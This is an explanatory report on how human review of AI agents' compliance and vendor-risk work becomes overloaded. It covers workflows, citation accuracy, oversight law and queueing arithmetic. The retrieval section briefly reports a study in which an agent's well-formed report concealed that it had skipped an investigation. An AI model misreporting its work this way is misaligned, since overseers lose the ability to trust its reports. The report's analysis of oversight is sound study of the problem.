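# Human review of AI agents' work in compliance and vendor-risk assessment: how the load grows and how it can be reduced

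## How AI-assisted vendor-risk and compliance review works

A company that hands its payroll, customer records or payments to an outside supplier also takes on that supplier's weaknesses. In a vendor-risk assessment, the company checks whether the supplier protects data, obeys the law and has the money to stay in business. Compliance teams in banks do a related job on customers, looking for payments that may conceal the proceeds of crime. Both jobs consist largely of gathering documents, comparing them with a standard and writing down what is missing. Companies have begun to give this part of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with several steps, such as collecting documents and drafting a risk finding. A human reviewer then checks the agent's output and can accept, change or reject it.

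A company can double its agents' output in an afternoon, but doubling its number of trained reviewers takes much longer. Checking then becomes the slowest step, or reviewers check the work only superficially.

Most of the published numbers on the size of this work come from firms that sell software for it. Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026), produced with the software seller ProcessUnity, surveyed 1,465 IT and security practitioners. Their organizations had an average of 2,643 third parties and assessed 36% of them, or about 951. In ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), a fuller version of the same survey, 63% of respondents said one assessment takes their team more than 40 hours. A company that did 951 assessments every year at 40 hours each would need roughly 21 full-time people.

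Few smaller firms have anything like that. Ncontracts' *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026* (2026), also from a software seller, surveyed financial-services professionals between November 2025 and January 2026. One or two dedicated employees ran 63% of the programs, and about half oversaw 300 or more vendors (Ncontracts gives both 51% and 53%). The consultancy EY (2025), which ran its survey with Oxford Economics, agrees at least that the number of third parties per company has risen sharply.

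### One supplier file from request to monitoring

Suppose a company wants to hire a payroll provider. At intake, the agent reads the request and the draft contract and records the service, the data involved, the countries and any subcontractors. The reviewer has to check that record against what the business actually plans to do. In a typical error described in a post from ISACA, an association for IT audit and risk professionals, a department declares that it will share no data with the supplier, although a service of that type can hardly run without it. Wolters Kluwer's *Where AI delivers value in third-party risk management* (2026), again from a software seller, warns that an AI system will base its later analysis of a wrongly classified vendor on wrong information, and that it cannot tell which of two conflicting company records is true.

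The agent then proposes an importance tier for the supplier based on inherent risk, which is the risk before counting the supplier's safeguards. Access to payroll data would normally put our provider near the top. In the Ncontracts survey, 43% of institutions classed no more than 5% of their vendors as critical, so a program with 300 vendors might have 15 that get deep and continuing scrutiny. A reviewer should check the low rankings most carefully, since a supplier wrongly placed in a low tier will get little attention afterwards.

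The tier determines which security questionnaire the supplier receives. One common set is the SIG, from the membership body Shared Assessments, whose *SIG EV Questionnaire* spans 21 risk domains. According to its *Which SIG Should I Use?* (2023), the short SIG Lite suits lower-risk suppliers and the longer SIG Core suits medium to high risk. Published question counts vary, partly because the questions change every year. ComplyDog, a vendor blog, found counts of 825 and 855 for Core and from 126 to 150 for Lite, and puts the whole question library at 1,855. Cloud services have a yes/no questionnaire, the CAIQ, which accompanies the 207 controls (specific safeguards, such as removing a departing employee's access) in Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026). The short form in Cloud Security Alliance's *CCM-Lite and CAIQ-Lite* has 138 questions.

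The agent can send the questionnaire, follow up with the supplier, flag blanks and contradictions, and compare the answers with last year's. It cannot make the supplier reply, and Ponemon Institute's respondents said that 27% of third parties never do. The questionnaire also doesn't specify which answers are right, and ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* tells customers to determine that themselves. The reviewer therefore checks the standard the agent applied and whether anything besides the supplier's own word supports a "yes".

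The usual outside evidence about a supplier's controls is a SOC 2 report. Certified public accountants issue SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to KPMG, a SOC 2 report describes the supplier's controls, highlights deviations from their intended design and assesses whether they operated consistently. It can cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is mandatory, according to a guide by RedOps Cyber Intelligence, which also explains the two types of report. For a Type 1 report, the auditor tests the design of controls on a single date, and for a Type 2 report, their operation over a period, usually three to twelve months.

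An agent can summarize such a report in a minute, but the summary may leave out what matters to this particular customer. The report that Mango (2026), a maker of practice-management software for accountants, shares with its customers is a Type 2 report on security alone. A customer worried about outages will find no opinion on availability in it. Mango also runs on Amazon Web Services, and Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports* (2025) advises customers to obtain separate reports on subcontractors that matter to them. Deloitte's checklist for reviewers also includes:

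- whether the report covers the service and locations the customer uses
- how much time has passed since the audit period ended
- whether the auditor qualified the opinion, and which controls failed in testing
- which controls the customer must run on its own side; the report lists these, but the auditor does not test them

A clean result can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Compass IT Compliance's *How to Read a SOC 2 Report* explains that "no instances of occurrence" means nothing triggered the control during the audit period, so the auditor could not test it.

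A reviewer may also need to check whether the audit took place. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) recounts a whistleblower's allegations that the compliance startup Delve generated fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence of controls. Corporate Compliance Insights adds the allegation that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. Delve disputes aspects of the claims. The AICPA states on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations against an unnamed compliance vendor. An agent that reads one supplier's file at a time is unlikely to notice that hundreds of reports share their wording, though software that compares files across suppliers could.

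Once it has the documents, the agent drafts findings. For example, it might report that the payroll provider encrypts its backups but has not tested its recovery plan, citing a passage for each claim. The reviewer checks the claims against the passages and then decides whether the untested plan matters. The compliance manager Sumit Sharma describes four outcomes for a vendor request: allow it, stop it, adjust it (by sharing less data, for example) or pass it to a legal, privacy or security specialist. Sharma insists that people, not the workflow software, must define what counts as enough evidence.

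Vendor review continues after the contract is signed. Agents can watch for breaches, expired certificates and changes of ownership, and each signal can become another draft for someone to read. Many companies have barely started this monitoring. Of the Ponemon Institute's respondents, 45% hear about changes in a vendor's risk once a year or never. Agents would fill that gap cheaply but add to the reviewers' work.

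### How an agent retrieves and cites evidence

The passages attached to a finding come from retrieval. Software cuts the company's documents into passages and labels each with an identifier, a date, a supplier and the people allowed to read it. When the agent checks whether the payroll provider encrypts its backups, a search program discards passages about other suppliers and passages the user may not see. It ranks the rest by how close they are in meaning to the question, which it estimates by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A language model then uses the top few passages to draft the finding and puts a passage's identifier after each claim.

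In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system of this kind for money-laundering alerts. The system also removes near-duplicates, gives priority to the latest version of a policy and reserves places for different kinds of evidence, so that ten similar transactions do not crowd out the customer's profile. A separate program then checks that every cited passage exists and that amounts and dates match, and sends faulty drafts back for correction.

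Retrieval can still fail in several ways. The decisive passage may rank just below the cut-off, or its document may be missing from the store. The agent may retrieve last year's policy instead of the current one. It may also retrieve text on a related topic that does not serve the aim of the assessment, a problem that *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) identifies in similarity searches for questionnaire items. Or the agent may cite a real passage that does not support its claim.

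Torres and colleagues measured the last of these on synthetic alerts, since banks rarely release real ones. When a language model worked without retrieval, 62% of its citations pointed to evidence that existed. Retrieval raised the figure to 96%, and the full system, which also tested whether the answer changed when the evidence did, reached 98%. But only 88% of the full system's sentences cited evidence containing the names and figures they mentioned. Even that figure can overstate support, because a passage can contain the right company and amount without supporting the conclusion.

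*EAIR* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that audits records of other AI agents' work. When a report structure was required, 98.8% of the agent's citations led to a real place in the record, compared with 48.3% when it wasn't. Switching to a model from another vendor changed the figure by only about three percentage points. But a well-formed citation doesn't prove that the agent inspected the cited material. *EAIR* describes a case in which the structured report and the log of the agent's tool use revealed that it had skipped an investigation.

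Some of these errors take the reviewer much longer to find than others. A reviewer can catch an unsupported claim in a minute or two by opening the cited passage. But checking citations doesn't reveal passages the agent missed. To find those, the reviewer has to search the original documents, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

### The path of a money-laundering alert

Much of the measured evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from banks' anti-money-laundering work, and little comes from vendor-risk teams. The anti-money-laundering process is shorter than the review of a supplier file. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, divides it into five parts: identifying unusual activity, managing the alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report and monitoring the customer afterwards.

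If a bank's monitoring software flags a customer for making nine cash deposits of just under $10,000 each, an agent can gather the account history, the customer's profile and any earlier cases. It can then recommend dismissing the alert, continuing to monitor the customer or escalating to a full investigation. The investigator checks whether the pattern is real and whether it has an innocent explanation, such as a shop banking its takings. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. *Suspicious Activity Reports (SAR)*, from the US bank regulator OCC, gives the deadline as 30 days after the bank first detects the facts, or at most 60 days if it has not identified a suspect.

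Most alerts are false alarms. In the synthetic test by Torres and colleagues, a simple rule-based monitor caught 78% of the suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts it flagged were suspicious. Their full system raised that share to 53% while catching 75% of the suspicious alerts, so nearly half of its escalations would still have wasted an investigator's time.

Under the examiners' procedures in FFIEC's manual, the volume of alerts and investigations from a bank's monitoring system "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". Vendor-risk teams do roughly that kind of tailoring when they leave 64% of their suppliers unassessed.

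Regulators have reduced some of the work around deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report. In answers to banks' questions, published by the Federal Reserve, they explain that a bank need not separately review a customer after filing a report just to see whether the activity continued. JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* notes, citing the same answers, that the law does not require banks to document a decision not to file. However, FFIEC's procedures direct examiners to check that a bank has a process for documenting those decisions, so a cautious bank may well keep recording them.

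Findings about alert review apply only partly to supplier files. An alert covers a limited set of transactions and receives one of a few labels, whereas a supplier file can run to hundreds of pages and end in a negotiation. The time per case will differ greatly, but the pressure on a reviewer with too many cases is probably much the same.

### Where the person stands in the process

A company can have people review an agent's work at three points. With approval before an action, nothing takes effect until a person agrees, which suits decisions such as sending payroll data to a new provider. With review of exceptions, routine outputs take effect automatically and a rule selects the rest for review, for example those that involve a high-tier supplier or contradictory evidence. Escalation means sending an output to a reviewer before it takes effect, and the escalation rate is the share of outputs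 sent this way. With checking afterwards, the reviewer examines outputs that have already taken effect, usually a sample. This shows how often the agent errs and lets the company correct mistakes such as a wrong risk rating, but it comes too late to recall data the company has already sent. For some decisions, the law limits which of these options a company can use.

Market-research firm IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) proposes moving tasks out of full human approval one at a time. In vendor-risk work, its sign that a task is ready is that the agent and reviewers agree at least 98% of the time over a statistically significant number of cases, and no reviewer has had to correct a high-severity output. IDC would leave the onboarding of new suppliers to people and considers standard reassessments nearly ready.

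This test can mislead because a reviewer who accepts everything produces 100% agreement. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias. A company can learn about the agent from agreement only if the reviewers actually checked its work. One way to find out is to have some of them judge a sample of cases before they see the agent's answer.

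### The arithmetic of review load

The amount of review work that agents create is a product of three quantities:

**review work = outputs × escalation rate × verification time**

Verification time is how long a reviewer needs to check one output against its evidence. In an invented but plausible example, agents produce 1,000 findings a month and escalate 30% of them to a reviewer, who spends 20 minutes on each, or 100 hours in total. At 5,000 findings, the total rises to 500 hours. To get back to 100, the company must cut the escalation rate to 6% or the time per finding to four minutes. If nobody decides which, hurried reviewers will probably spend less time on each finding, since they can do that without asking anyone. Utilization is the hours of work divided by the hours available, and waiting times climb well before it reaches 100%.

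Each piece of evidence attached to a finding adds to the time a reviewer spends on verification. If a reviewer spends five minutes on judgment and three on each cited passage, a finding with five passages takes 20 minutes and one with fifteen takes 50. An agent that attaches every passage it found as a precaution can therefore multiply the load by two and a half without adding any findings. Experiments are needed to determine whether the additional passages help the reviewer catch more errors.

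The three quantities also affect one another, so savings are easy to overstate. Suppose 1,000 outputs all go to a reviewer, who spends five minutes on each of 800 easy ones and 40 minutes on each of 200 hard ones, for a total of 200 hours. If the company stops escalating the easy ones, the escalation rate drops by 80% but the work drops by only a third, to about 133 hours, because the hard ones remain. Checking one in twenty of the easy outputs afterwards would add back a little over three hours.

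## What counts as meaningful human review

A company can reduce its review load by escalating fewer outputs or spending less time on each. For some decisions, laws and banking supervisors restrict both. Most of these restrictions are based on the idea of meaningful review, which means that the reviewer has the time, evidence, competence and authority to change the outcome. The main texts cover competence and authority at some length, evidence less, and time hardly at all.

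### The EU AI Act

The best-known rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers only the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider (usually the company that builds the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

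Article 14 requires human approval of each output only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. In those cases, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For everything else, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The article sets no limit on the number of cases per reviewer.

Most of the duty falls on the provider. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A reviewer's workload is part of that context, and the company using the system controls it. That company must also assign competent people to oversight, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. If it builds its own agent for a high-risk purpose, it can also take on the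 provider's much heavier duties.

Vendor-risk assessment is not on the high-risk list in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list of uses in those areas as exhaustive. The nearest entry covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons, so an agent that studies only a payroll company's balance sheet falls outside it. Suppliers who are individuals need more care, because the draft counts sole traders as natural persons. An agent that screens freelancers might also fall under the entry on recruiting and selecting people.

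The creditworthiness entry has an exception for detecting financial fraud. Under the draft guidelines, it applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify for the exception, but they fall outside the entry unless they also help to assess someone's credit. The exception doesn't cover all fraud detection. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that flags applications for public benefits as possibly fraudulent counts as high-risk even though a case handler takes over every flagged application.

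So a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a reviewer. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't help either, because the draft treats agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the AI does a narrow or preparatory task. For example, a tool that summarizes medical reports for a benefits decision can stay out of the high-risk class, but only if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That review takes up much of the time the summary would have saved.

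The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the final version is due at the end of 2026.

### Decisions about customers and other individuals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is stricter about individual decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

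Under the EU data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, a decision still counts as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it. The reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar rule, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

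In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, an agent's risk rating could count as the decision if the bank's reviewers almost always follow it.

Article 22 protects people, so it does not apply to a finding about a supplier that is a company. It probably does apply to closing an individual customer's bank account after a money-laundering alert. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, due to apply from July 2027, lets banks use AI for decisions about customers, including companies, but requires "meaningful human intervention" when they accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship or change the depth of their checks. This requirement matters more than Article 14 for the workflows discussed here.

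### Banking supervision in the United States and Singapore

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the OCC issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It directly covers vendor-risk assessment but lacks the force of law. Banks should match their checks to the risk of each relationship and most closely examine suppliers that support critical activities. They remain responsible for work they hand to a supplier. The guidance does not require a person to sign every finding, but a bank would still have to show an examiner why it accepted a supplier, and an agent's recommendation alone is unlikely to be enough.

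Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, as The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports. Institutions should choose controls in proportion to the harm that poor performance could cause and the autonomy they give the system. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives examples ranging from proofreading emails, which needs only basic policies, to credit decisions, which need stringent scrutiny. The guidelines on governance and risk assessment take effect in October 2027, and those on human control of AI systems take effect a year later. MAS plans to consult on further guidance for agents in 2027.

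The guidelines also hold institutions accountable for AI that their suppliers run. A vendor-risk team in Singapore will therefore need to ask many suppliers more questions, and its reviewers will need to check the answers.

In July 2026, MAS and a group of banks and technology firms published a framework for AI agents called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Before an agent's action takes effect, a checkpoint compares it with the agent's mandate and risk limits and records the result. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that participants have tried this in compliance reviews, among other areas. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. According to Fintech News Singapore, it mainly targets agents that can act on their own. It would naturally suit an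 agent that approves low-tier suppliers by itself, but not one that only drafts findings.

### Sign-off on every output or review in proportion to risk

People who want a signature on every consequential output have three main reasons. If a decision does harm, somebody must answer for it. A customer or supplier who objects needs to reach a person with the power to reverse the decision. And an auditor needs a record of who approved what. JPMorganChase lists "clear human accountability" among its controls for agents, although the same list reserves escalation for higher-risk actions.

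Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that where errors can do severe or irreversible damage, the number of serious failures matters more than the error rate. An agent that errs in 2% of 1,000 findings produces 20 wrong ones, while a better agent that errs in 1% of 5,000 produces 50.

Wei You Pan, who works for the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that human review should be proportionate. Pan starts with cost, citing a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Pan would base the level of review on an action's effect on the customer, the money at stake, whether the action can be reversed and how uncertain it is. A suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty may deserve human judgment, in Pan's view, but assembling documents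 within tight permissions may not. Pan concedes that a checkpoint may have to stay for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

The two sides disagree mainly about which outputs are consequential. A reminder email to a supplier does not need a person's approval, but almost everybody would want a person to approve the transfer of payroll data. The difficult outputs are those that seem minor but have large effects later. For example, an agent might assign a supplier too low an importance tier, and a rule that scales review to the agent's own risk rating would miss that mistake.

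### The responsibility vacuum

Both sides also assume that a signature shows somebody checked. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that it can't show this at high volume. They write about software development, where agents write code, automated tests run on it and a person approves the change, but they extend the argument to any field that combines fast automated decisions with individual approval.

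When agents generate decisions that need approval no faster than a reviewer can properly verify them, the reviewer can understand each decision and answer for it. As the rate rises above that level, the reviewer has less time for each decision. Once it exceeds the reviewer's capacity by some factor, too little time remains to reconstruct why the agent reached its result, and the reviewer approves based on surface signs. Romanchuk and Bondar call the outcome a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it.

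In the earlier example of 1,000 findings a month, the reviewers' 100 hours were just enough for the 300 escalated findings, so G equaled H. At 5,000 findings a month, G rises to 1,500, and the same hours allow four minutes for each escalated finding. Checking a cited passage takes three minutes, so a reviewer can check only one of the finding's five passages and has one minute left for judgment. The approval log looks the same as before, which weakens the audit-trail argument for universal sign-off.

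Romanchuk and Bondar expect the usual response, adding automated checks, to make matters worse when reviewers are already overloaded. Reading a green tick takes a second and reading a source document takes minutes, so hurried reviewers rely on the ticks. In a supplier file, a tick might confirm only that every cited passage exists. Over time, reviewers stop routinely opening the documents and lose the understanding that verification depends on. Their capacity to verify, H, then falls even though the team's size and hours haven't changed.

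Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual. They support it with schematic examples instead of data and hold that it doesn't require measuring τ. That is true if the claim is only that some volume will overwhelm any fixed team, but a manager needs to know whether the team is at half the threshold or twice it. They also describe the change as abrupt, but Naito cites research on patent examiners that fits a gradual decline at least as well. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

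The claim about automated checks depends on what a check does. If it settles a question completely, such as whether two dates match, the reviewer can skip that question and H rises. If it blocks a forbidden action before anyone sees it, G falls. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) tested this second kind on a simulated purchasing task. No action broke a hard rule as long as the software applied the rules exactly, and violations rose with errors in the software. But such a system enforces only the rules somebody wrote, and Besanson says it does not by itself make an agent compliant or safe. Romanchuk and Bondar's warning applies best to a third kind of check, which reassures the reviewer about a question it hasn't settled.

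The derivation also assumes that every decision needs its own approval and that nobody is responsible for decisions in bulk. It covers only decisions that are irreversible or high-stakes. Many vendor-risk outputs are neither, so a company has more flexibility in reviewing them than the model allows.

### Responsibility for batches or whole systems

Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for a company whose agents work faster than its reviewers. It can slow the agents to the reviewers' pace, which preserves individual responsibility but gives up much of the speed. It can make someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system. Or it can let the system decide and accept the consequences as an organization, though they consider the legal framework for this largely undeveloped.

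That list leaves out hiring more reviewers because, in their view, it only moves the threshold. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. The 30% rate is only an illustration, and Naito's model describes patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much outsiders submit. A company, however, chooses how many findings its own agents produce, so slowing them down is a realistic option.

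Under batch responsibility, one named person might own all of a month's routine reassessments of low-tier suppliers. The owner would set the rules for escalation, check a random sample and have the power to withdraw the batch or stop the agent. If careful checks of 300 randomly chosen findings turn up no errors, the owner can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At 20 minutes each, those checks take 100 hours, the whole team's time in the example above. But 300 checks support the same conclusion whether the batch has 5,000 findings or 50,000.

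The weakness of batch responsibility is that an acceptable average error rate can include a disastrous error. A 1% error rate is tolerable in checks for missing certificates, but not if one of the errors sends payroll data to a fraudulent supplier. The person responsible for a batch also can't tell a customer why the bank closed a particular account. The protections in the GDPR and the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation apply to each decision, so batch responsibility can't replace individual review of the decisions they cover. For most findings about companies, none of the texts discussed here appears to rule out batch responsibility.

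### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, raises a more basic objection to relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some stress the official's discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that all three kinds assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the evidence, including experiments on automation bias, suggests they cannot do so reliably. He argues that the policies also do harm by making a faulty system look safe and by shifting blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who signed off on its output.

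Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

Human reviewers can do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles, including explaining a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to specify which role the reviewer has and to provide the conditions needed to perform it. A reviewer who misses many errors may still be useful as someone customers can appeal to. But these other roles do little to justify human review in vendor-risk assessment, where the reviewer is there mainly to catch errors.

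Another reply is to accept Green's demand for evidence and try to meet it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests for the AI Act's oversight duty. In the simplest, an assessor works through a checklist. At the other end of the range, researchers measure whether oversight is effective in practice, which takes far more resources. An assessor can use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer has an override button, but not that the reviewer would notice when an override is needed.

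Green wrote about governments and citizens, and a company choosing a payroll provider has no obvious need for a public vote. But Green's demand for evidence also applies well to companies. A company that cites human review as its safeguard should be able to show that its reviewers catch errors, and someone other than the team that wants to use the agents should judge the evidence.

### A test of meaningful review

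A company can put five questions to any arrangement in which people check agents' work:

- Do the reviewers' available hours cover the number of escalated outputs multiplied by a measured verification time?
- Can reviewers open the original documents, including those the agent did not cite, and do they?
- Do they know the subject well enough to disagree with the agent, and do they know how it usually fails?
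- Can they reject or change an output on their own authority, without a penalty for the delay?
- When someone plants known errors among the outputs, how many do the reviewers catch?

The last question is necessary because a low correction rate, like the high agreement in IDC's test, may only mean that reviewers accept everything. For batch review, the same questions apply to the sample, and the owner must also have the authority to withdraw the whole batch.

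## Queueing models of review load

A review team needs more hours than its average workload because findings arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. When reviewers run out of work on a quiet morning, they can't use the idle hours later, but the excess work from a busy morning stays in the queue. In the example of 1,000 findings a month, the escalated findings took 100 hours to check and the reviewers had 100 hours, so the backlog would grow over time. A team can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how much spare time it needs to prevent this.

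### Utilization and Little's law

Utilization depends on three quantities:

- λ (lambda), the number of files that reach the reviewers per hour, which is the agents' hourly output multiplied by the escalation rate
- c, the number of reviewers
- μ (mu), the number of files one reviewer can check per hour, which is 1 divided by the verification time in hours

Utilization, written ρ (rho), is then

**ρ = λ / (c × μ)**

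Suppose four reviewers each take an average of 30 minutes per file. Together they can check eight files an hour. If six files arrive per hour, utilization is 75%.

If ten files arrive each hour and the team can review eight, utilization is 125% and the backlog grows by two files an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour day. After 20 working days, 320 files are waiting, and a new file has 40 hours of review work ahead of it. If arrivals then fell to 7.2 an hour, the backlog would shrink by only 0.8 files an hour and take 50 working days to clear.

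The 40 hours come from dividing the backlog by the number of files the team finishes per hour. This is an application of Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961 and reviewed half a century later in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011):

**L = λ × W**

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average number that arrive per hour, and W is the average time in hours that each item spends there. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and review times, as long as the averages are stable. A manager can use it to estimate delays without timing each file. If 48 files are waiting on average and six arrive per hour, the average wait is eight hours.

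Little's law doesn't predict how long the backlog will be. That requires assumptions about how files arrive and how long each one takes.

### Random arrivals and the Erlang C formula

The standard formula for a team with one shared queue comes from Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. It assumes that files arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate, and that reviewers take the next file in the queue as soon as they are free. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. If the average review took 30 minutes, about 5% would take more than 90.

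Let A = λ/μ, which is the number of reviewers that the arriving work would keep fully busy. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new file has to wait:

**P(wait) = B / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = Aᶜ / (c! × (1 − ρ))**

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by all the smaller whole numbers, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The terms before the final B represent the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and B represents those in which all are busy. P(wait) is therefore the share of time when everyone is busy, as *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) explains. The average wait before a review begins, written Wq, is

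**Wq = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)**

The denominator of this fraction is the team's spare capacity in files per hour. With six files arriving an hour, A is 3, the terms before B add up to 13, and B is 13.5. P(wait) is therefore 13.5/26.5, or 51%. Dividing that by the spare capacity of two files an hour gives an average wait of about 15 minutes.

| Files arriving per hour | Utilization | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Average number of files waiting |
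|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75% | 51% | 15 minutes | 1.5 |
| 7.2 | 90% | 79% | 59 minutes | 7 |
| 7.6 | 95% | 89% | 134 minutes | 17 |
| 10 | 125% | nearly 100% | keeps growing | grows by 16 a day |

Between the first row and the third, arrivals rise by 27% and the average wait becomes almost nine times as long, mostly because spare capacity shrinks from 2 files an hour to 0.4. A manager who has seen the team cope at 75% and then at 90% utilization could easily underestimate how much the next few points will lengthen the wait.

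Some files wait much longer than the average. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) applies the same formula to computers that run language models and derives the whole distribution of waits. The probability of waiting longer than w hours is P(wait) multiplied by e^(−(cμ − λ)w). At 7.2 files an hour, 16% of files wait more than two hours and 3% wait more than four.

Small teams need proportionally more slack than large ones. At 75% utilization, files would wait an average of 90 minutes for a single reviewer, compared with 15 minutes for the team of four. The same queueing textbook lists a system with 1,029 servers and enough work to occupy 1,000 of them. Its utilization is 97%, yet only 26% of arrivals have to wait. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (2017) discusses a staffing rule that explains the difference. To keep the chance of waiting roughly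 constant, a growing team needs spare capacity in proportion to the square root of its workload. A workload that would fully occupy four people might need two more, while one that would occupy 100 might need only ten more.

Most vendor-risk programs in the Ncontracts survey were run by one or two employees, and teams that small can't run at 90% utilization without long delays. Giving each reviewer a separate list of suppliers also lengthens delays. If the four reviewers each kept their own queue at 90% utilization, the average wait would rise from 59 minutes to four and a half hours, because one reviewer could be idle while another had files waiting. A company might still accept that delay so that reviewers get to know their suppliers.

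### Why faster drafts can lengthen the queue

Erlang C takes the verification time as given and does not model what happens after a wrong approval. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) adds the work that comes back after such an error. It compares a team that does each task by hand with one that reviews AI drafts, and treats each team as a single server with a fixed supply of attention.

A reviewer first spends r hours on a draft. Some errors escape, with a probability p(r) that falls as r rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. It never falls below a floor, because no amount of review would reveal some errors. An escaped error later returns as rework, for example when an auditor finds that a supplier's recovery plan never existed. The average human time per AI-assisted task is therefore

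**average time = r + p(r) × average rework**

The sum leaves out the time needed to generate the draft because generating it takes people almost no time. AI reduces the workload only if the sum is smaller than the time the task would take by hand.

To get from workload to waiting time, Bartolucci and Vivo use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. It requires random arrivals but allows any distribution of task times. For one reviewer,

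**Wq = λ × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))**

T is the human time a task takes, and E[T²] is the average of its square, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Long tasks count so heavily for two reasons. A ten-hour task is ten times as likely as a one-hour task to be in progress when a new file arrives, and on average it has ten times as much work left.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer's manual tasks take one hour on average, with a variance of 0.25, so the mean squared task time, E[T²], is 1.25. With AI, the reviewer spends 0.3 hours on each draft, and 5% of drafts come back needing ten hours of rework. The average time per task falls by 20%, to 0.8 hours, but E[T²] rises to 5.39, almost entirely because of the 5% of tasks that take 10.3 hours.

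| Tasks per hour | Manual utilization | AI-assisted utilization | Manual wait | AI-assisted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 0.63 hours | 2.25 hours |
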